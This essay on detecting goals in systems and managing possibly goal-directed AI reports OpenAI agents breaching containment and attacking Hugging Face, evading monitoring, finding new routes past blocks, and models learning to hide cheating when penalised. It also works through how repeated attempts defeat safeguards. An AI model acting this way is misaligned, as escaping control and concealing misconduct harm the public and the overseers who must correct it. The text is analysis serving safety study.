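Like films, measurements and summaries can give false impressions. Measuring a list's progress by how many neighbouring pairs were in order made ordinary sorting look like a detour. Investigators at OpenAI used a language model to condense thousands of messages and feared that its summaries might mislead them.

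Critics ask whether Levin and Resnik are mistaking complexity and unpredictability for intelligence. Levin and Resnik reply that complexity, unpredictability and the appearance of purpose are not reasons to credit a system with intelligence, and that only experiments can settle whether it is intelligent.

### Morgan's canon and the danger of underestimating

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. He had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate. Tony used to put his head through the railings, and one day he happened to lift the latch with it. He gradually became quicker at opening the gate. Trial and error is enough to explain this, but a visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that Tony understood latches.

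This caution is useful when researchers look for goals in many unfamiliar systems. Suppose one in 50 systems has a goal, and a test is positive for 90% of systems with a goal and 10% of those without. Among 1,000 systems, the test picks out 18 of the 20 that have a goal, but also 98 of the 980 that don't, so about 84% of the positive results are wrong. Requiring a positive result on a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce this to about 38%.

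The canon can also be too strict. We can always give a lower explanation afterwards by listing what the animal did in each situation. Someone who accepts such a list as enough will never credit anything with planning. Morgan was not this strict, and later added that the canon allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the ability.

We can treat the canon as a starting estimate. Suppose we begin with odds of 1,000 to 1 against our simulated mouse being a planner. The test with swapped exits can favour planning by about 43 million to 1, which would change the odds to about 43,000 to 1 in favour. If someone runs the test and gets this result, even a very cautious observer should change their mind.

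Levin and Resnik worry that nobody will test whether cells can solve problems, because scientists have little reason to run the test if they assume that cells can't. They would therefore use experiments to find out whether the tools of physics, control engineering or behavioural science work best on a system.

They are right that the canon shouldn't decide which experiments to run. But they warn that enough added assumptions can rescue almost any theory, and this applies to goals too, since we can always say a flatworm's goal has changed if it grows a second head. The canon is a sensible way to choose between explanations that predict equally well, until someone finds a test that distinguishes them.

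### Knowing the steps or knowing the end

We know exactly how each step of the Game of Life follows from the last, but for many patterns we can't tell where they will end up without running them. With a capable agent, we can sometimes predict the outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, explains this using the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky can't tell what move Kasparov will make, and can only guess the best move that Yudkowsky himself can find. He would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster in the same position, so believing that Kasparov is the better player changes Yudkowsky's prediction of who will win but not his prediction of any single move.

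In the essay's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport.

We can measure the difference on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. A walker starts in the top-left corner and wants to reach the bottom-right corner by a shortest route. That takes nine moves right and nine moves down, in any order. The number of possible routes is:

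18! / (9! × 9!) = 48,620

If all the routes are equally likely, our uncertainty about the route is log₂ 48,620, or about 15.6 bits, but we have no uncertainty about the end because every route leads to the same corner.

A second walker tosses a coin before each of 18 moves to choose between right and down, and can walk off the edge of the grid. We have 18 bits of uncertainty about its route and roughly 3.1 bits about where it ends up. It finishes in our corner only about 19% of the time.

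If we block the square in the fifth row and fifth column, 17,640 of the shortest routes disappear and 30,980 remain. The first walker can still reach the corner, so we still predict that it will end up there. A walker that had memorised one of the original routes at random would have a 36% chance of hitting the obstacle.

For a pattern in the Game of Life, these sums would give zero bits for both the route and the end, since the starting position and the rule determine everything. We lack the result of a calculation that nobody has done. Running the pattern gives us that result but doesn't help us predict another pattern. Knowing the first walker's goal lets us predict where thousands of routes end without following any of them.

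An unpredictable route to a predictable end doesn't prove that a system has a goal. A commenter in the discussion thread *seq rerun belief in intelligence* points out that we can't predict a single coin toss but can be confident that many tosses will come out close to half heads. Coins have no goals, yet in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

Interfering with the tosses shows how they differ from goal pursuit. If we turn the first 100 of the 10,000 coins to heads by hand and toss the rest, we should expect 4,950 more heads, or 5,050 in all. The later tosses don't offset the 50 extra heads, which just become a smaller share of a growing total. The friend driving to the airport, however, would take another road if one were closed. We can also predict the number of heads from the odds of each toss, but we couldn't predict Kasparov's win from how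 often he moves each piece.

Pinball is a similar case. The research group AI Impacts explains that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. After 12 hits, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times and is as large as the discs, so nobody can predict the path any further. Yet if nobody touches the flippers, we know the ball will end up in the drain. Gravity pulls it there, so we don't need a goal to explain the outcome. If we plug the drain, the ball comes to rest on the plug.

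Even for a real agent, predicting the end doesn't tell us what happens on the way. In our grid, the walker had a 36% chance of crossing the square we blocked, which would matter if crossing it did damage. We also need some idea of the agent's options. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. OpenAI's agents had no such limit in practice, because their options turned out to include other companies' computers.

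### Why a new goal is harder to forecast

Forecasts like these start from a known goal, which lets us ignore the details of the system. If we don't know which goal a system will have, we have to work forwards from its parts, what they learn and the surroundings they meet, as we do with a cellular automaton. Zhang and colleagues say that no mature science can predict what goals a system will have, or how well it will pursue them, for systems other than animals with brains.

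The CoinRun agent's goal could have been the coin, the end of the level, the wall or just running right. If we consider these equally likely, we have two bits of uncertainty, and watching the agent play another million training levels doesn't reduce it. Moving the coin largely ruled out the coin as the goal, which left three possibilities, or about 1.6 bits. Every observation of a known agent can improve our estimate of its skill, but only some observations help us tell which goal a new agent has acquired.

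In that example, we at least had a list of possibilities. Someone who knew how OpenAI had trained its agents might have expected persistence and cheating, but would probably not have listed the aim of deceiving a grader that didn't exist. A group also has possibilities that its members don't have separately. For example, the prices that a pair of pricing programs returns to depend on how both programs happened to learn.

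New goals can be partly forecast, because the process that shapes a system narrows the range of goals it might pursue. Natural selection makes it likely that an ant colony will look for a safe nest, and training for profit makes it likely that pricing programs will find some way to earn more than the competitive level. The kind of goal is easier to forecast than the exact target.

### Does autonomy make a system undecidable?

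In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) argues for a much closer link between agency and unpredictability. Azadi claims to prove that for any truly autonomous system, there are questions about its future that no general method can answer, and presents this as a principled way to tell autonomous systems from others.

Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its immediate input, its own logic contributes to its choice of actions, and it can read from and write to its environment. In the proof, Azadi treats the environment as the tape of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The agent reads a symbol, writes another and moves along the tape. Such an agent can run any program, so the halting problem applies to it, as it does to the Game of Life.

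The Game of Life shows that a system can be undecidable without having a goal. Azadi's own example of an irreducible process is Rule 110, a cellular automaton with a single row of cells, which can also run any program. The theorem is only that autonomy leads to undecidability, so these examples don't contradict it. But they count against using undecidability to tell autonomous systems from others. Azadi's definition of autonomy doesn't include a goal, so a Turing machine carrying out a pointless calculation could meet it.

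The theorem also fails for simple agents. Suppose our mouse can be on any of seven squares, the cheese can be in either arm or already eaten, and the mouse remembers whether its last turn was left or right. It chooses its next move based on what it smells and remembers. It meets all three conditions, since it can change its environment by eating the cheese. The whole system has 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 states. If the mouse follows a fixed rule, the system must repeat a state within 42 steps, and it then keeps repeating the same cycle. We can therefore find out whether it will ever reach a certain state by running it for 42 steps.

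Azadi accepts that questions of this kind are decidable for machines with a fixed, finite memory. The proof that they are undecidable for autonomous agents adds an unlimited environment and the ability to achieve arbitrary goals, and it uses an agent whose rule is chosen to suit the purpose. It therefore shows that the questions are undecidable for some agents that meet the three conditions, but not for all of them.

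When an irreducible system follows a fixed rule from a known start, simulating more steps takes more work, but the shortest description of its history hardly grows. The rule, the start and the number of steps are enough to reproduce the whole history, and writing down "one million" takes only about 20 bits. It is therefore wrong to claim that such a system keeps producing new information on the grounds that the shortest description of its history grows in proportion to the number of steps.

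Azadi also says that AI systems can't have genuine agency, although a computer program can fit the paper's basic definition of an agent, which is a set of states with rules for changing them. A later definition adds requirements, such as actions that nobody could list in advance.

Even where undecidability applies, it need not prevent a useful forecast. A thermostat could contain a computer running a program that nobody can prove will ever stop. As long as that program doesn't control the heating, we can still predict that the room will be about 20 degrees.

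### Causal emergence as an early sign

A measurement that warned of a new goal before the behaviour appeared would be valuable. The main candidate is causal emergence, which roughly means that the state of the whole system predicts the future better than the states of its parts do. Researchers measure it in different ways.

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed one measure of causal emergence in 2013. Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth, it stays where it is. If we put it into each state equally often, knowing its state gives us 0.54 bits of information about the next one. If we only distinguish the first seven states from the eighth, and set up these two conditions equally often, we get 1 bit. The measure counts this as causal emergence because the coarser description gives more information.

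The gain in this example comes entirely from choosing the eighth state more often. If we also set up that state one time in eight under the coarse description, we again get 0.54 bits. The calculation also requires us to know what follows from every possible state, and even a 15-by-15 grid in the Game of Life has more than 10⁶⁷ possible states. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, object that the method depends on strong assumptions that rarely hold in practice.

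Their own approach works from ordinary observations. They choose a feature of the whole, *V*, and ask whether it predicts the future better than the parts do separately. A simple version of their test is:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum of I(part now; V later) over all the parts

Here *I* is the information that one thing gives about another. For example, three lamps might switch on and off at random, except that whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even never changes. Seeing one lamp gives us no information about whether the next number will be odd, but seeing all three gives us 1 bit, which is enough to know for certain. Ψ is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and a positive score means that the feature is causally emergent.

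A negative score is inconclusive. Suppose instead that the three lamps always match one another and never change, and *V* is whether they are lit. We can determine *V* from any one lamp, so Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2, because the formula subtracts the same bit three times. This could be a serious problem for detecting goals in groups, because a team whose members all have the same goal resembles these lamps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might score low for this reason.

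Rosas and colleagues tested their measure on the Game of Life. They set up two moving or stationary patterns facing each other on a grid of 15 by 15 cells, ran the rule for 1,000 steps and used the types of pattern present as *V*. The score was clearly positive, at 0.58, because the types of pattern at the start gave 0.99 units of information about the types at the end, while the separate cells gave only 0.41 in total. What survives a collision depends on the kinds of pattern that meet, and any single cell gives little information about that. A system can therefore pass the test without having a goal.

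They also tested ten simulated birds that fly towards the flock, line up with their neighbours and avoid getting too close. The score was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. No lasting flock formed when they did so strongly, and when they didn't do so at all, each bird gave so much information about the flock's centre that the score was negative. A third test used electrical recordings from 64 places on a macaque's brain. The score was positive for the signals that predicted the movement of its wrist as it reached for something.

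Both the macaque, which was presumably reaching with a goal, and the Game of Life patterns, which had none, passed the test for causal emergence. The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a part and which feature they choose. Causal emergence can therefore help show that a system is worth describing as a whole, but it doesn't show that the system is pursuing a goal.

Pigozzi and Levin (*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026) looked for a link between causal emergence and learning. They trained neural networks on six tasks, from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in a simplified version of Minecraft. They used different learning methods and two types of network, with ten runs for each combination. Every 5,000 steps, they paused training and measured causal emergence in 64 of the network's internal numbers.

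They then tried to predict each network's final reward from the first 20% of its training. In all six tasks, causal emergence predicted this better than any one of five standard measures, such as how varied the network's internal numbers were. Compared with the five measures combined, causal emergence alone did worse in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the combination improved the predictions in three tasks and made no significant difference in the other three. It therefore seems to add some information to the standard measures, though not reliably.

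Pigozzi and Levin also tested whether causal emergence changed in the same direction as reward over the whole of training. It did in five tasks, with scores from 0.35 to 1.00 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the Minecraft-like game, the score was −0.95, an almost exactly reversed relationship. They suggest that the networks may have spent longer exploring in that game. Short-term changes in causal emergence had almost no connection with reward. They say that their results can't establish whether causal emergence helps a network to learn.

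An earlier study by the same researchers with Adam Goldstein found that causal emergence increased in simulated gene networks after the networks learned to associate two stimuli. Both results link causal emergence to learning, but they don't show that it can detect a goal. Every network in the reward study was learning to earn a reward, so the study had no systems without a goal for comparison.

The pricing programs would make a good comparison. Researchers could measure causal emergence in pairs that are learning together, pairs with random tables, and trained programs whose partners keep changing. It might be a useful warning if it rose only in the pairs learning together, and before their prices settled, but a poor one if it was just as high in the pairs with random tables.

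Even with a reliable warning, we might not know which goal was forming. Pigozzi and Levin predicted how much reward a network would earn, but in CoinRun's training levels, agents with different goals can earn the same reward.

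## How to manage a system that may have goals

Rain and mice can both get in through a hole in a wall. Filling the hole keeps out the rain, but the mice may look for another way in. Someone who checks the next morning will find a dry floor and no mice, so they can't yet tell which problem will come back.

OpenAI's staff were in this position in July 2026, after repairing the software service that agents had broken into. According to OpenAI, three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet by another route.

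Suppose a system can reach an outcome by five routes. If it picks one at random in advance and sticks to it, blocking four routes prevents the outcome 80% of the time. If it can look for an open route, blocking four only delays the outcome. Finding a second route doesn't prove that a system has a goal, since water behind a leaky dam does the same, but whoever manages a system that switches routes has to allow for this whether or not it has a goal.

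A system that keeps trying can get past safeguards that would stop almost any single attempt. Suppose it must get past three independent controls, each of which fails one time in ten. A single attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If each failed attempt also has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that stops further attempts, the chance of success falls to about 2%. The risk is higher if the system learns from its failures.

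### Four ways to intervene

Removing parts should work if the rest of the system can't replace them. Removing a honeybee queen, for example, ends the colony only if the workers have no suitable larva to raise as a new queen.

Changing the target or incentive should work if we can identify the system's goal and alter it. The system then makes most of the corrections itself. For example, the Sokoban network mostly stopped walking in circles when researchers gave it an easier way to wait.

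Changing how the parts of a system communicate should work if the goal depends on their coordination. Pricing programs without memory, for instance, collude less easily when they change their prices at different times. Changing communication is less likely to work if every part already has the goal, because the parts can look for a new way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did. It can also disrupt useful communication. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool and doesn't consider communication between agents harmful in itself.

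Dividing a system should work if its parts can't pursue the goal separately. If they can, division can produce several systems with the same goal, as when a scratched embryo becomes conjoined twins. Stopping a system works for as long as it can't restart itself. A five-second pause ended the 2010 flash crash because the crash needed uninterrupted feedback. A pause merely postpones the problem if the system resumes with the same goal.

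The first intervention also serves as a perturbation test of whether the system has a goal. If the problem returns by a different route, the manager has some evidence of a goal and should be less confident that the next repair will last.

### When a new incentive leads to a different problem

An incentive can change behaviour without producing the goal its designer wanted. Suppose an AI agent earns 10 points for passing a test. It passes 10% of the time if it works honestly and 90% if it cheats. The designers add a penalty of 20 points for cheating and catch half of all cheats. Honest work now earns 1 point on average, and open cheating loses 1 point (9 − 10). But if the agent can reduce its chance of being caught to 10% through effort equivalent to 2 points, hidden cheating earns 5 points (9 − 2 for effort − 2 for the average penalty), so training on this incentive would favour concealment.

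Baker and colleagues found something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intention and often went on cheating. OpenAI's plan to discourage unsafe actions with extra reward models, which score behaviour during training, carries the same risk because reward models can only penalise what they detect. OpenAI also plans to train models to be more honest about their actions, which would help if the honesty extends to situations where nobody can check.

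Designers can test whether an agent has learned only to avoid the penalty for cheating, much as researchers tested an agent in CoinRun by moving the coin. They can put the trained agent in a situation where cheating seems impossible to detect and secretly record what it does. If it has learned only to avoid the penalty, it should cheat.

### From rewiring to argument

Levin arranges methods of control along a "continuum of persuadability". These are four points along the way:

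| Method | Example | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | Replacing a gear in a clock | How the parts work |
| Changing a set point | Turning a thermostat's dial | Where the target is stored and how to alter it |
| Training | Rewarding a dog for coming when called | What the dog wants and can learn |
| Argument | Giving a colleague a reason to change plans | What the colleague believes and values |

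Levin and Resnik choose between methods by how much effect each has per unit of control, as with the one-day frog-leg treatment. Someone who switches a heater by hand 20 times a day makes 2,000 adjustments in 100 days. With a thermostat, they can set the dial once.

The wrong method can also make the system work against us. If we cool a heated room by opening a window, the thermostat turns the heating on. Turning down the thermostat avoids this. Levin and Resnik hope doctors can likewise rewrite the targets that tissues store, so that the body doesn't produce "unwanted compensatory responses" to a treatment.

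The ratio depends on what we count. Training a dog takes months, so it looks efficient only if we spread the effort over years of good behaviour. The criterion also leaves out who else can use the same method. In the Hugging Face incident, agents persuaded one another to join projects and even to give up their runs. Being easy to persuade made them easier for a well-meaning person to direct, but also for other agents to recruit. OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist messages from unverified channels.

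Some evidence suggests that instructions can be an efficient control for language models. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some preliminary experiments when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. OpenAI changed both at once, so the improvement may not come from the instructions alone. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large group. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise break in, the reduction lowers their number from 1,000 to ten, and one of those ten could show the other agents how.

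### Proposals for groups of AI agents

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues objected that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact with each other. They proposed testing groups of systems for dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people, colluding or overriding safeguards, and running open-ended simulations to see what behaviour develops. They also wanted researchers to check how well these tests match real use, because a group that behaves well in a small simulation can behave differently at full size. Their research agenda includes monitoring collective agents, intervening on them and learning from financial regulation.

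Monitoring a group means recording what its members send each other as well as what each member does. The July message board received over 1,000 messages in its first three hours, but only about 22 per agent. An alarm set at 500 messages for the whole service would have gone off, but one set at 100 messages per agent could easily have missed this activity.

In its August 2026 report, OpenAI made commitments in four areas. It promised to contain agents with several independent barriers, so that one failure would not let them out. It promised to extend automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, aiming to cover every use in which a model has tools. It also promised to train and test models more for safe behaviour, including in groups, and to set clearer rules for responding to incidents, with unauthorised coordination between agents as one of the triggers. If staff can't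 establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the people who designed the monitoring already knew what to look for. Staff also had an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so an alert alone is not enough. The rule about pausing addresses that mistake more directly than better detection does.

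Hammond and colleagues also warn that AI systems meant to check one another might collude. OpenAI already has one model review another's risky actions in some of its products. It reports that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July records it tested. But a test on old records doesn't show what the reviewer would do if the agents could send it messages, so a group-level test should let the agents message the reviewer.

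### What OpenAI has done since

The commitments were soon tested. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. OpenAI found that the agents could reach the internet and "communicate across isolation boundaries", as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

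The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

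On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. OpenAI aspires for these documents to be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. By November, the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

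Raj also describes Control Room, a central system that cuts off a job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if the system itself fails. The switch therefore doesn't depend on the job's cooperation, which is sensible if the job may contain an agent with a reason to continue. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to intervene, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. In the summer, the decision was the slow part, with two weeks passing between the June alert and the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents might also continue a stopped job's project, so the tools OpenAI plans for halting all jobs of a certain type matter more for groups.

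On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to internal models, data and staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, two days after signing the agreements, OpenAI announced that its monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools.

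### Weighing the two mistakes

A manager can make two mistakes, treating an agent as a mechanism or treating a mechanism as an agent. Suppose the first costs 50, perhaps because the system escapes a weak barrier, and the second costs 5 in unnecessary precautions. If *p* is the probability that the system is an agent, precaution has the lower expected cost when:

50 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

This is true when *p* is above 5/55, or about 9%. Precaution can therefore be right even if the system is probably a mechanism. The threshold changes with the costs:

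| Cost of treating an agent as a mechanism | Cost of treating a mechanism as an agent | Precaution pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 50 | 20 | 29% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |

The calculation assumes that precautions work perfectly. If they prevent only half the loss from an agent, they save 25 instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 5/30, or about 17%.

Estimating the probability that a system is an agent is harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose two managers see a positive result from a test that detects 90% of agents and wrongly flags 10% of mechanisms. The first manager's estimate rises from 1% to 8%, just below the threshold, while the second's rises from 10% to 50%. Neither can check their starting estimate against a good record of similar systems, because few groups of advanced agents have existed and researchers have studied even fewer. Agency also comes in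 degrees, so the managers may disagree about what they are estimating. A narrower question would help, such as how likely the system is to find another route within a week if they block its current one.

Further testing is most valuable near the threshold. At a probability of 9%, either choice has an expected loss of about 4.5, so a perfect test would be worth up to 4.5, compared with only 0.05 at 0.1%. If the test itself could let a dangerous agent out, the manager would have to subtract the expected loss from that risk from the test's value.

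### Who is responsible when nobody intended the result

Hammond and colleagues warn that accountability can become diffuse when no single AI system causes a harm. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in human organisations. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents with judgements of their own, and that we can hold these groups responsible.

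Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Imagine a committee of three that will run a risky test only if the test is useful and the containment is good enough:

| Member | Is the test useful? | Is the containment good enough? | Should we run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent. If the committee votes on the two reasons and follows the result, it runs the test even though two of its three members oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that a group can't always follow the majority view on each question and stay consistent.

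List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. A well-organised company can meet all three. They argue that if we blamed only individuals, nobody would be held responsible for some harms, and people could set up organisations to escape blame. Holding the company responsible doesn't excuse the people who designed its procedures or carried out its decisions.

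Critics deny that the group itself is responsible. Manuel Velasquez argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that a company acts only through its members, so blaming the company can let the guilty members escape. Lars Moen objects in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023) that List and Pettit overlook strategic voting. In our example, the second member could stop the test by falsely voting that it isn't useful. An observer who treated the committee as one agent would miss the reason for its decision.

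In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI meets List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility more clearly than its agents do as a group. The company could decide whether to continue the test, had been warned and had the power to stop it. The agents had rules about ownership and vetoes, but no procedure for judging as a group whether the attack was right. Fining or blaming the agents as a group would also achieve little, because OpenAI controls whether they run at all.

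In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs and created foreseeable threats by testing risky models in an unsafe environment. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of it. He argued that some risks appear only when a system operates in real conditions.

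OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. That matters for deciding who intended the attack, but much less for deciding whether the company took reasonable care. We can hold a dog's owner responsible for ignoring earlier bites even if the owner didn't order the next one. OpenAI might not have been able to predict which company its agents would attack, but it could have foreseen that they would break out again.

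Judging what a company should have foreseen requires a record of earlier incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these cases public.
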